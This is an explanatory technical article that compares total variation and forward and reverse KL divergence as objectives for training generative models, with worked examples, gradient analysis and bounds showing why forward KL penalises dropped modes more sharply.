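# Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence as training objectives, and why KL penalises dropped modes more sharply

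## The two measures and the two errors

Total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence both measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Statisticians use them to compare hypotheses, and engineers use them to train generative models, which produce text, images or forecasts by sampling from a probability distribution. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced KL divergence in 1951 as the average information that one observation provides for telling two hypotheses apart. In training, either measure can express the mismatch between the data's distribution and the model's as a single number for the training procedure to reduce. Some mismatches add far more to that number than others, so the choice of measure affects which mistakes the trained model makes.

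### A forecaster's two mistakes

Spring days in an imagined mountain valley are usually either cold or, when a warm wind comes over the ridge, warm. Over many years, 50% of the days are cold, 10% mild and 40% warm. These shares are the data distribution, p. A forecaster publishes their own probabilities for the three kinds of day, which are the same every morning. These are the model's distribution, q.

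The cold days and the warm days are the modes of p. A mode here is a region or group of outcomes where probability is concentrated, such as a cluster of similar images or one of several ways to solve a maths problem.

Suppose the forecaster has never heard of the warm wind and gives warm days zero probability. This forecast has dropped a mode. A forecast also drops a mode if it gives warm days only a tiny probability, far below their 40%. Another forecaster knows about both kinds of day but can't tell which is coming, and so predicts mild weather. This error is misplaced mass, which is probability that q puts where p has almost none. A text generator can make both errors. Given a question with two good answers, it might never produce one of them, or it might produce a garbled blend of both.

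The two errors often occur together, because probabilities sum to one and any probability removed from a mode of q must go elsewhere. But a mode can be dropped without the other error. A forecaster who drops the warm days and moves all 40 points to "cold" has misplaced nothing in this sense, since cold days are common.

Suppose a forecaster makes both mistakes in moderation, predicting 60% cold, 20% mild and 20% warm days. This forecast gives warm days half their actual share and mild days double theirs.

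| Outcome | p | q | Difference | Smaller of the two | p log(p/q) | q log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.091 | 0.109 |
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.069 | 0.139 |
| Warm | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.277 | −0.139 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.117 | 0.109 |

### Total variation

Total variation (TV) is half the summed difference between the two distributions:

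TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

In the valley, the total variation distance is half of 0.40, or 0.20. We halve the sum because any excess probability q gives to some outcomes is missing from others, so the sum counts it twice. For continuous outcomes such as temperatures, an integral over densities replaces the sum.

Total variation (TV) also equals one minus the overlap, Σ min(p(x), q(x)). The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference. Over all outcomes, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to TV, so the overlap is 1 − TV, or 0.80 here.

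In its third form, TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event, where an event is any set of outcomes. The event made up of every outcome that is more likely under p than under q has this largest gap. In the valley, that event is warm days alone, which have probability 40% under p and 20% under q, a gap of 20 points. "Anything but cold" has a gap of only 10 points. TV is symmetric in p and q, and ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common.

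The overlap gives the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, a way to speed up a large language model. A small draft model proposes the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the large model checks the proposal. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026) states that the large model accepts token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give to x. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), so x is both proposed and accepted with probability min(p(x), q(x)). Summing this over all tokens gives an acceptance rate of exactly 1 − TV.

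TV also answers a question about telling the two distributions apart. Someone flips a fair coin, draws one outcome from p or from q accordingly, and shows it to a judge who knows both distributions. The judge does best by naming whichever distribution makes the outcome likelier, and is then right with probability

½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)) = ½ (1 + TV)

In the valley this comes to 60%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Han (2026) proves an equivalent result in *Information Theory for Statistics and Learning*, which is that the judge's two error rates, one for each distribution, must add up to at least 1 − TV.

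TV can be surprisingly high for long texts. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, compared two inference engines, the software that runs a language model for its users. Both engines ran the same small model with identical weights. For 500-token texts on one reference prompt, the estimated TV was 0.586, so an ideal judge could name the engine from a single text about 79% of the time. When the researchers rescored the same texts in batches of other sizes, the estimate fell to 0.363 and 0.423. They advise reporting the measurement conditions with any such distance.

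Finally, TV limits the error in average payoffs. If a quantity always lies between 0 and B, its averages under p and q can differ by at most B × TV. Suppose a kiosk in the valley takes between 0 and 500 euros a day. However its takings depend on the weather, an owner who plans with q will misjudge the daily average by at most 100 euros. The error is largest if the kiosk earns 500 euros on warm days and nothing otherwise, which gives a true average of 200 and a forecast average of 100. Price and colleagues count this bound among the attractions of TV, since a small TV between two language models limits how much any fixed evaluation score can differ between them. The guarantee depends on the ceiling B. If a warm day can also bring a flood with no upper limit on the damage, a small TV doesn't limit the error in the average loss.

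### KL divergence in both directions

KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from the data, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under p divided by its probability under q. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the valley's forecast, the divergence is 0.117 nats. The forecaster overstates the probabilities of cold and mild days, so their terms are negative, but the positive term from the understated warm days outweighs them.

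Since the data come first in this formula, it goes by the name of forward KL, and "KL" alone will mean this direction. Reverse KL swaps the roles:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

Reverse KL averages over outcomes drawn from the model. In the valley it is 0.109 nats, close to the forward value, because the forecast probabilities are all within a factor of two of the true ones. The two directions can differ much more, and forward KL grows without limit as q's probability for an outcome that p can produce approaches zero. The asymmetry arises because forward KL weights each outcome by its probability under p, while reverse KL uses its probability under q. An outcome that the data never produce therefore adds nothing to forward KL, and one that the model never produces adds nothing to reverse KL.

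In data compression, KL(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per outcome when outcomes from p are encoded with the ideal code for q. That code uses −log₂ q(x) bits for outcome x, so outcomes that are common under q get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords. In an example from Han's lecture notes, the letters a, b and c occur with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Encoding them as 0, 10 and 11 takes 1.75 bits per letter on average. Giving the one-digit codeword to b instead reduces the average to 1.5 bits, the best possible. The first code would be ideal if the probabilities were ½, ¼ and ¼, and the KL divergence from the true probabilities to these is exactly the extra 0.25 bits.

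The betting version is perhaps easier to feel. A bettor spreads all of their money over the possible outcomes each day, in proportion to the probabilities they believe. If outcome x pays o(x) per euro staked, a bettor who trusts q multiplies their wealth by q(x)o(x) when x happens, and one who knows p multiplies theirs by p(x)o(x). The difference between their average logarithmic growth rates is

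Σ p(x) log(p(x)o(x)) − Σ p(x) log(q(x)o(x)) = KL(p‖q)

The odds cancel, so the loss from trusting q is the same whatever odds the bookmaker offers. In the valley, the bettor who trusts the forecast typically falls behind the better-informed bettor by 11% a day and has about 3% as much money after thirty days.

This way of thinking goes back to J. L. Kelly's 1956 work on information and gambling. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) treats the simplest case, a bet at even odds on an event with true probability p, where the best stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of one's money. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, that means staking 20% on heads. Money then grows at about 0.020 nats per toss, which is the KL divergence from the true coin to the fair coin implied by the odds. The same text warns that anyone who overestimates their edge bets too much, and the expected gain then drops quickly.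 Many bettors therefore stake only part of the amount the formula gives.

Meteorologists score real forecasts this way. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, proposed a logarithmic score called ignorance and related it to data compression and to the returns from bets placed in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Hagedorn and Smith (2009) turned the betting interpretation into a game called Weather Roulette, which expresses a forecast's skill as an effective daily interest rate for audiences unfamiliar with bits.

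KL and TV also respond differently to repetition. KL adds up over independent days, so thirty days of the valley's weather carry thirty times 0.117 nats of evidence against the forecaster. TV cannot exceed 1, and it approaches that limit as the record gets longer and the judge becomes nearly certain.

### One family

For all their differences, the measures have a common form. Take a convex function f (one whose graph never bends downwards) with f(1) = 0, and average it under q over the ratio of the two probabilities:

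D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

Any measure of this form is an f-divergence. Writing t for the ratio p(x)/q(x):

- f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives TV.
- f(t) = t log t gives forward KL, since q × (p/q) log(p/q) = p log(p/q).
- f(t) = −log t gives reverse KL.

A ratio above 1 means the model makes an outcome too rare, and a ratio below 1 means it makes the outcome too common. The shape of f therefore determines how heavily each kind of error is penalised. Dropped modes have large ratios, where the function for TV rises in a straight line while t log t keeps getting steeper. Where q is exactly zero and p is not, the ratio has no finite value, so the definition uses p(x) times the limiting slope of f, which is finite for TV and infinite for forward KL.

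The common form also implies that total variation and both directions of KL are zero only when q = p. As long as q gives some probability to everything that p contains, the average of p/q under q is 1, so adding a multiple of t − 1 to f changes nothing. We can therefore use t log t − t + 1 for forward KL and −log t + t − 1 for reverse KL. Both functions, like ½|t − 1| for total variation, are zero at t = 1 and positive everywhere else. The average of such a function is zero only if the ratio is 1 for every outcome.

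### Why maximum likelihood minimises forward KL

Most generative models never meet KL under its own name. Their designers train them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. In practice they minimise the average log loss, −log q(x), over the examples. This is forward KL in disguise, and the proof takes two lines:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x)

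= (a constant that does not depend on the model) + (the average log loss of q on data from p)

Lowering the second term lowers the divergence by the same amount. The constant is minus the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the data are and which no model can reduce.

*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) reaches the same conclusion by starting from the probability of the observed data. If a die is rolled n times, the probability that a candidate model q would produce the observed counts of each face shrinks roughly like e^(−n × KL(p‖q)) as n grows, where p stands for the observed frequencies. If the valley's weather followed the forecaster's q, a 100-day record with 50 cold, 10 mild and 40 warm days would have a probability on the order of e^(−11.7), or about one in 120,000, before a correction that matters less as the record lengthens. The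 model with the smallest KL therefore gives the observed record the highest probability.

Language models fit the same description. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) treats ordinary training on text as a special case in which the implicit teacher is whatever process wrote the text. The usual training loss in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning is then forward KL from that teacher to the student.

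### When the choice matters

TV, forward KL and reverse KL are all zero exactly when q = p. A model that could represent p exactly, with unlimited data and training, would therefore learn p under any of them. The choice of objective matters only when at least one of these conditions fails.

The model may be too simple to represent p. Draft models for speculative decoding typically have 1 to 5% of the large model's parameters, and Samarin and colleagues' case against training them on KL centres on this small size. A perfect draft model would both minimise KL and maximise the acceptance rate, but a small one has to get some tokens wrong, so the one with the lowest KL may not have the highest acceptance rate.

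Training compares q with a sample from p rather than p itself, and a small sample can miss a mode entirely. A mode with a 1% share is absent from 100 independent observations about 37% of the time. When that happens, neither measure computed on the sample can penalise the model for dropping the mode. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how forward KL forces a language model to keep some probability on every sequence in its training corpus, but this constraint applies only to sequences in the corpus.

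Training may also stop before it reaches the minimum, and two losses with the same minimum can have quite different slopes away from it. For a draft model that starts from random weights and has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, Samarin and colleagues derive a strong initial slope for KL and an extremely weak one for TV, so the same number of training steps can produce very different models.

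## What each measure charges for a dropped mode and for misplaced mass

Suppose a maths problem has two correct methods. In the training data, 90% of the solutions use algebra and 10% use a diagram, so the data distribution p has two modes. The model's distribution q gives the diagram method probability δ and algebra probability 1 − δ. As δ falls from 0.1 to 0, q goes from matching p exactly to dropping the diagram mode.

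### Dropping the smaller of two modes

For any δ up to 0.1, the three measures are

TV(p, q) = 0.1 − δ

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 log(0.9/(1 − δ)) + 0.1 log(0.1/δ)

KL(q‖p) = (1 − δ) log((1 − δ)/0.9) + δ log(δ/0.1)

| δ | TV | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0999 | 0.596 | 0.105 |
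| 0 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.105 |

TV is 0.09 when the model uses a diagram once in a hundred answers (δ = 0.01), and it rises only to 0.1 if the model never uses one. Forward KL grows without bound as δ approaches 0. Once δ is small, each further tenfold cut adds about 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 nats.

Reverse KL levels off as δ goes to zero, like TV. It averages over the model's own outcomes, so its term for the diagram method, δ log(δ/0.1), also goes to zero. The remaining term, from the model's overuse of algebra, approaches log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats.

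The two directions get their nicknames from this contrast. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* lists "mass-covering", "zero-avoiding" and "inclusive" for forward KL, and "mode-seeking" and "exclusive" for reverse KL. The nicknames describe how a model tends to behave when it can't match p.

The case in the table's last row occurs in practice. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each token's raw score (its logit) and divides by the total, so no token gets exactly zero. But engineers often set some probabilities to zero afterwards. Price and colleagues give the examples of two systems, one sampling from the 20 most likely tokens and the other from the 30 most likely, and of a system that censors swear words. Either change makes KL infinite but barely affects TV. In their comparison of two inference engines with identical weights, about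 half of the estimated TV at 500 tokens came from texts containing a token to which one engine gave zero probability.

Samarin and colleagues had the same problem in training. Some draft models for speculative decoding have a shortened vocabulary, which gives every omitted token a probability of zero and makes KL infinite. To train on KL, the researchers had to delete the omitted tokens from the large model's distribution and rescale the others, so the draft model learned to match an altered target. TV works with the original distribution because an omitted token just adds zero to the overlap between the two distributions.

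A model can also assign zero probability to an outcome that is missing from the training data. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a yes-or-no outcome whose "yes" is rare. If "yes" has a probability of 0.1% and never appears in the training examples, maximum likelihood sets its probability to zero. TV between the true distribution and the model is then 0.001, while KL is infinite. The expected KL over all possible datasets is also infinite, for any number of examples, because there is always some chance that a dataset has no "yes".

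### Misplacing mass

The opposite error is to produce things that the data never contain. Let the model keep the right balance between algebra and diagrams but spend a share η of its probability on garbled solutions, which p never produces:

q = (1 − η)p + η × (any distribution over outcomes where p is zero)

The model gives each genuine solution 1 − η times its probability under p, so the ratio p/q is 1/(1 − η) for everything in the data. Forward KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, which gives −log(1 − η). TV equals η. Reverse KL is infinite for any η above zero, because the model sometimes draws outcomes that are impossible under p.

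| Error | TV | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| q drops a mode of weight ε and scales up the rest | ε | infinite | −log(1 − ε) |
| q puts a share η where p is zero | η | −log(1 − η) | infinite |

Exchanging p and q turns one error into the other, which is why the KL entries swap places. TV is symmetric, so it has the same value for both errors.

For small η, forward KL is close to η, so it nearly equals TV. It rises to 0.69 nats at η = 0.5 and only 4.6 nats at η = 0.99, when 99 of every 100 solutions are garbage. By contrast, a model that solves every problem correctly but never draws a diagram has an infinite forward KL.

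The comparison is less lopsided if the model gives the diagram method a small probability δ instead of dropping it entirely. A KL divergence of 4.6 nats is large compared with the other entries in the two-mode table, and δ would have to fall to about 4 × 10⁻²² to produce it.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) considers a mixture that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and outputs white noise otherwise. The mixture gives each image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats per image. That loss is tiny on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture could therefore score much higher than a respectable rival even though 99% of its samples are noise.

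Theis and colleagues show that the mixture can still work well for classifying images or filling in missing pixels. The good component gives a real photograph a much higher likelihood than the noise component does, so the noise has almost no influence on the result. They also describe the reverse case, a lookup table of training images with imperceptible noise added. Its samples look perfect, but its log-likelihood on new images is very poor because it has dropped nearly everything outside the training set.

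In text, small amounts of misplaced mass add up over many tokens. Suppose a language model picks a nonsensical token with probability 1% at every step and is otherwise perfect. Its forward KL is only about 0.01 nats per token, but the probability that a 500-token answer contains no nonsense is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Over whole 500-token answers, TV is therefore about 0.993 and forward KL is about 5 nats.

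### When KL is the gentler measure

KL penalises small shortfalls less than TV does. If the model gives the diagram method 9% instead of 10%, TV is 0.01 and forward KL is about 0.0006 nats, which is about 17 times smaller. Near a perfect match, KL grows with the square of the error, while TV grows in proportion to it.

For a mode of weight ε to which the model gives probability δ, the slopes are

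d KL/dδ = −(ε − δ)/(δ(1 − δ))

d TV/dδ = −1

KL is steeper than TV when ε − δ is larger than δ(1 − δ), which happens once δ falls below 1 − √(1 − ε). This threshold is 0.051 for the diagram method and very nearly ε/2 for rarer modes, so a further cut raises KL more than TV only after the model has roughly halved the mode. For the diagram method, the total KL exceeds the total TV only once δ falls to about 0.02, a fifth of the correct share.

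These crossing points assume that KL is in nats. In bits, every KL value is 1.44 times larger and the crossings come sooner. Changing units doesn't alter the shape of the curves, so KL still penalises mild neglect of a mode lightly and near-total neglect heavily.

KL also penalises neglect of a mode only lightly when the mode is rare, because it weights each outcome's term by its probability under p. If the model makes a small mode of weight ε a thousand times too rare, forward KL is about 5.9ε, or 0.006 nats for a mode with a 0.1% share. Halving the model's probability for the diagram method gives a forward KL more than three times as large.

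Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, prove a guarantee that makes this dependence explicit. If forward KL is at most D and a mode has weight at least α under the target, the model must give it more than

α × e^(−D/α − 1)

With D = 0.1 nats, a mode of weight 10% is guaranteed to keep a weight of at least 1.35%, and the true minimum is about 1.7%. The guaranteed minimum falls to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a mode of weight 1% and to about 10⁻⁴⁷ for one of weight 0.1%. Qu and colleagues describe the result as a barrier against mode collapse, but it gives small modes almost no protection unless D is smaller still.

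Another limitation is that their method, which fine-tunes language models by reinforcement learning, computes KL only over a group of responses the model has just sampled. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, fine-tune an image generator on a similar principle, with 27 sampled images per prompt. They point out that KL over the group goes to infinity if the model's probability for any image the target favours falls to zero. But a kind of image that never appears in the group has no term in the sum, so the model isn't penalised for dropping it.

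Chen and colleagues look at the neglected data as a whole. They define the coverage profile as the probability, under p, of outcomes that the model makes at least N times too rare. Forward KL is the mean of log(p/q), and the coverage profile describes how often that logarithm is very large. For N greater than e, they prove that

coverage profile at N ≤ KL(p‖q)/log(N/e)

A model with a forward KL of 0.1 nats can therefore make at most 1.7% of the data a thousand times too rare. This bound is nearly exact, since making a single mode of weight 1.7% that rare would account for almost all of the 0.1 nats. The KL value alone would not show whether the model had lost such a mode.

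### The pull on a lost mode

Training by gradient descent depends on the slope of the loss, and in a softmax model the slope that matters is the one with respect to the logits. Samarin and colleagues derive it for forward KL and TV. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the same result for forward KL and adds reverse KL. For each outcome, the gradients are

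- forward KL: q − p
- TV: ½q(s − s̄), where s is +1 if q is too high and −1 if it is too low, and s̄ is the average of s under q
- reverse KL: q(log(q/p) − KL(q‖p))

The last two gradients contain q as a factor, so they go to zero as the model's probability does. The gradient of forward KL instead approaches −p, where p is the missing mode's full share of the target probability.

In the two-mode example, raising the diagram method's logit by a small amount raises δ by δ(1 − δ) times that amount, so the logit has very little effect on δ when δ is tiny. Forward KL has a slope of −(0.1 − δ)/(δ(1 − δ)) in δ. Multiplying this by δ(1 − δ) gives a gradient of δ − 0.1 in the logit, because the steep slope of the logarithm exactly cancels the small factor from the softmax. TV has a slope of only −1 in δ, so its gradient in the logit is −δ(1 − δ).

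| δ | Forward KL | TV | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.050 | −0.048 | −0.035 |
| 0.01 | −0.090 | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| 0.001 | −0.099 | −0.0010 | −0.0047 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0999 | −0.0001 | −0.0007 |

A negative gradient means that training raises the logit. At δ = 0.05, the forward KL and TV gradients are about equal in magnitude. At δ = 0.001, the forward KL gradient is about a hundred times larger than the TV gradient. The model's error is greater here, so a good objective would presumably raise the logit more strongly. The sign s in the TV gradient depends only on whether an outcome is too rare, so it is the same for a token slightly below its correct probability as for one far below it.

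With a learning rate of 1, where each step changes a logit by the full gradient, bringing δ from 0.001 back to 0.05 takes about 23 steps under forward KL and about 500 under TV. Starting from 0.0001, it takes about 35 steps under forward KL and about 5,000 under TV. Each further tenfold loss adds about a dozen steps under forward KL but multiplies the time by ten under TV, so a training run of fixed length can end before the mode recovers. A higher learning rate would speed up recovery, but it would also enlarge every other gradient step in the model.

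These gradients apply if training can compare q with the whole of p, as when a student model learns from all of a teacher's probabilities. Training on single observations needs a separate calculation.

Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, found what looks like this weak pull in practice, for reverse KL. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student to imitate a 4-billion-parameter teacher by minimising reverse KL on text the student wrote. Before and after training, they took a fixed set of places in maths solutions where the original student and the teacher disagreed, and measured how far the student's probability for the token in the text fell short of the teacher's.

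Training reduced the share of places with a shortfall of at least 0.2 by 29.6%, but the share with a shortfall of at least 0.8 rose from 3.83% to 4.48%. One would expect this pattern from a gradient that fades when the student's probability is very low. A shortfall of at least 0.8 means that the teacher gave the token a probability of at least 80%, so the student was missing the main mode there.

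Peng and colleagues then added forward KL at the 20% of places where the two models disagreed most. The share of severe shortfalls fell to 2.79%, and mean accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 31.6% to 33.4%. With a larger student and teacher, accuracy rose less, from 44.6% to 45.2%. The experiment supports the gradient explanation but doesn't settle it, because the extra term also strengthened the training signal where the student had most to learn.

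### How far one measure limits the other

A small KL guarantees a small TV. This is Pinsker's inequality:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2)

If forward KL is 0.02 nats, for example, Pinsker's inequality limits TV to at most 0.1, so no event's probability can differ by more than 10 percentage points between the two distributions. Some texts, including *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (Sason and Verdú, 2015), define total variation as the full sum of |p − q|, without the half, which changes the constant in the inequality.

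The proof needs only the slopes from the two-mode example. Sort the outcomes into those that q makes too rare and all the others. Treating each group as a single outcome leaves TV unchanged and can't increase KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. Let p give the first group ε and q give it δ. As δ changes, KL − 2TV² has the slope

(ε − δ)(4 − 1/(δ(1 − δ)))

The product δ(1 − δ) never exceeds ¼, so this slope is never positive for δ below ε. The expression is zero at δ = ε and can only rise as δ falls from there, so KL is always at least 2TV².

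Pinsker's inequality works well for small divergences and fails for large ones. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that it becomes vacuous once KL reaches 2 nats, where it says only that TV is at most 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality covers this range:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(p‖q)))

Summing the smaller of p and q over all outcomes gives their overlap, 1 − TV, and summing the larger gives 1 + TV. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums is at least (Σ√(pq))². This is at least e^(−KL), because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. So 1 − TV² is at least e^(−KL), which rearranges to the inequality.

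For the model that outputs 99% garbage, forward KL is 4.6 nats and the true TV is 0.99. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.52, which is useless because TV cannot exceed 1, while Bretagnolle-Huber gives 0.995. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves another version, in which the overlap 1 − TV is at least about 0.69 × e^(−KL). Misplaced mass has an overlap of exactly e^(−KL), so the constant in a bound of this form cannot exceed 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) emphasises that Bretagnolle-Huber implies KL goes to infinity as TV approaches 1, whereas Pinsker's inequality only requires KL to reach 2.

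TV alone cannot bound KL from above. If a mode has weight ε under p and the model drops it, TV is ε but KL is infinite, however small ε is. Even if the model gives the mode a positive weight δ, a small enough δ makes KL exceed any chosen number while TV stays below ε. Sason and Verdú state more generally that distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV and still have an arbitrarily high KL. In training, a low KL guarantees a low TV, but a model with a TV of 0.01 may have completely dropped a mode that holds up to 1% of the data.

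An upper limit on KL depends on how small q can get. For a finite set of outcomes, Sason and Verdú prove that KL is at most log(1 + 2TV²/q_min), where q_min is the smallest probability the model gives to any outcome. This helps little with language models. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, q_min can't exceed 1 in 100,000, so for a TV of 0.1 the limit is at least 7.6 nats.

Binette (2018), in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, finds the exact limit when one knows the largest and smallest values of the ratio p/q. If these are M and m, the highest possible KL is

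TV × (M log M/(M − 1) + m log m/(1 − m))

Cases with only two outcomes reach this limit. At δ = 0.001, the diagram method is 100 times too rare and algebra has a ratio of about 0.90, so the formula gives the 0.367 nats in the first table. The second term in the brackets is always between −1 and 0, so for a large M the limit is roughly TV times log M. Making the worst-neglected outcome a million times too rare instead of a thousand times therefore only about doubles the maximum KL for a given TV.

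## Fitting one bell curve to two clusters

The model in the algebra-and-diagram example could match p exactly. The standard illustration of a model too simple to match p is a single bell curve fitted to data with two clusters.

A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, has two adjustable numbers, its mean m and its variance v (the square of its standard deviation). The notation N(m, v) stands for the curve with density

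e^(−(x − m)²/(2v)) / √(2πv)

### A large cluster and a small one

Let 90% of the data come from a cluster around 0 and 10% from a cluster around 10, both with variance 1:

p = 0.9 N(0, 1) + 0.1 N(10, 1)

Minimising forward KL means minimising the average log loss. If the data have mean μ and variance s², the average log loss of N(m, v) is

½ log(2πv) + (s² + (μ − m)²)/(2v)

This expression is lowest at m = μ for any v. At m = μ, its slope in v is 1/(2v) − s²/(2v²), which is zero at v = s². The best bell curve under forward KL therefore has the same mean and variance as the data, a result known as moment matching. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, gives the general rule for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussians. The forward KL fit has the same average as the data for every feature that defines the family, and for Gaussians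 those features are x and x².

Here the mean is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The variance is 1 within the clusters plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9 between them, so the fit is N(1, 10). The obvious alternative is N(0, 1), which matches the large cluster and leaves out the small one.

| Fit | Forward KL (nats) | TV | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 10) | 0.83 | 0.52 | 2.61 |
| N(0, 1) | 4.67 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

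Forward KL and TV rank the two fits in opposite order. Forward KL is the average log loss minus the entropy of p, which gives 2.570 − 1.744 = 0.83 nats for the first fit and 6.419 − 1.744 = 4.67 nats for the second, N(0, 1). Almost all of the 4.67 nats comes from the small cluster, where the log of p/q averages 47.7. The density of N(0, 1) falls so fast that at x = 10 it is about 5 × 10²⁰ times lower than p.

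The TV distance between p and a fitted curve is the difference between the probabilities they assign to the region where p is higher. For N(1, 10), this region consists of two intervals, from −1.68 to 1.45 and from 8.27 to 13.73. They contain 88.8% of p but only 36.9% of the fit, so the TV distance is 0.52. For N(0, 1), it is only about 0.10, because that curve misses only the small cluster, which holds 10% of p.

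N(1, 10) puts 23% of its probability between 3 and 7 and another 10% below −3, while p has only about 0.1% in each of those ranges. It also covers the small cluster poorly, with 2.9% of its probability between 7 and 13, where p has 10%. The term "mass-covering" therefore overstates its coverage, although N(0, 1) puts only about one part in a trillion of its probability there.

If the small cluster moves to 20, the forward KL of N(0, 1) rises to 19.7 nats, while the best fit, now N(2, 37), has a forward KL of 1.48. The TV of N(0, 1) stays at 0.10, because TV depends on how much probability the model misses, not on how far away that probability is.

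TV is also insensitive to some of the detail in the large cluster. N(0, 1) is about 11% too high there, so the curve can get wider without falling below p anywhere in the cluster. Every curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation between 1 and 1.11 has practically the same TV.

*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy experiment to motivate training text generators on TV. The experiment fits one Gaussian to a mixture with a major and a minor component. Minimising KL produces a flat curve with considerable probability in the empty region between the components, while minimising TV produces a curve concentrated on the major one. In the paper, the minor component stands for noisy training examples, such as summaries that contain invented facts, so ignoring it counts as robustness. If the minor component were a rare but correct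 way to solve a problem, ignoring it would count as dropping a mode.

### Two equal clusters

TV picks one mode of the 90/10 mixture, but descriptions of TV often present this as its general behaviour. Suppose instead that the clusters have equal weight, with means −4 and 4 and variance 1 each. The mixture p then has mean 0 and variance 1 + 4² = 17, so the forward KL fit is N(0, 17). This fit puts 37% of its probability between −2 and 2, where p has about 2%. Its forward KL is 0.72 nats, compared with 15.3 for N(4, 1), which is centred on the right-hand cluster.

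TV is almost the same for the two fits, at 0.51 for N(0, 17) and 0.50 for N(4, 1). Doubling the standard deviation of the one-cluster fit, which gives N(4, 4), lowers its TV only to 0.49. Moving from the broad fit to a single cluster would therefore barely improve a TV training objective, even though more than a third of the broad fit's samples land in the gap.

How the two kinds of fit compare depends on the distance between the clusters:

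| Cluster centres | Forward KL fit | TV of that fit | TV of a unit-variance fit on one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | N(0, 5) | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| −4 and 4 | N(0, 17) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| −10 and 10 | N(0, 101) | 0.76 | 0.50 |

When the clusters are close together, TV is much lower for a curve that spans both than for one that fits a single cluster, although p still has two separate peaks. When they are far apart relative to their width, a curve wide enough to reach both is so low that it overlaps little with either, and TV is lower for a curve that fits only one. TV is also lower for a curve that fits only one cluster when that cluster holds most of the data.

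Forward KL has a stranger failure if the bell curve's variance is fixed at 1. The average log loss then depends only on the distance between the curve's mean m and the mean of the data, so the forward KL fit to the clusters at −4 and 4 is N(0, 1). This fit puts 95% of its probability between −2 and 2, in the gap between the clusters, and has a TV of 0.94. Forward KL still ranks it above N(4, 1), with a divergence of 7.3 nats against 15.3, because the log loss of a bell curve grows with the square of the distance from its mean. The mean of N(0, 1) is 4 units from each cluster, while the mean of N(4, 1) is 8 units from the cluster that contains half the data.

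### Reverse KL and its local optima

Reverse KL penalises a dropped mode only slightly, so a curve that fits just one cluster scores well. When the clusters are equal, a curve centred on either one, at −4 or 4, has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with 2.10 nats for N(0, 17).

In the 90/10 mixture, N(0, 1) has a reverse KL of 0.11 nats and N(10, 1) has 2.30. The second is much worse but still a local minimum, so any small change to the curve raises reverse KL. Moving a unit-variance curve from the small cluster to the large one takes it through N(5, 1), where reverse KL is about 9.6 nats. Reverse KL is nicknamed "mode-seeking", but which mode training finds can depend on where it starts. A run that starts near the small cluster will probably stay there and miss 90% of the data.

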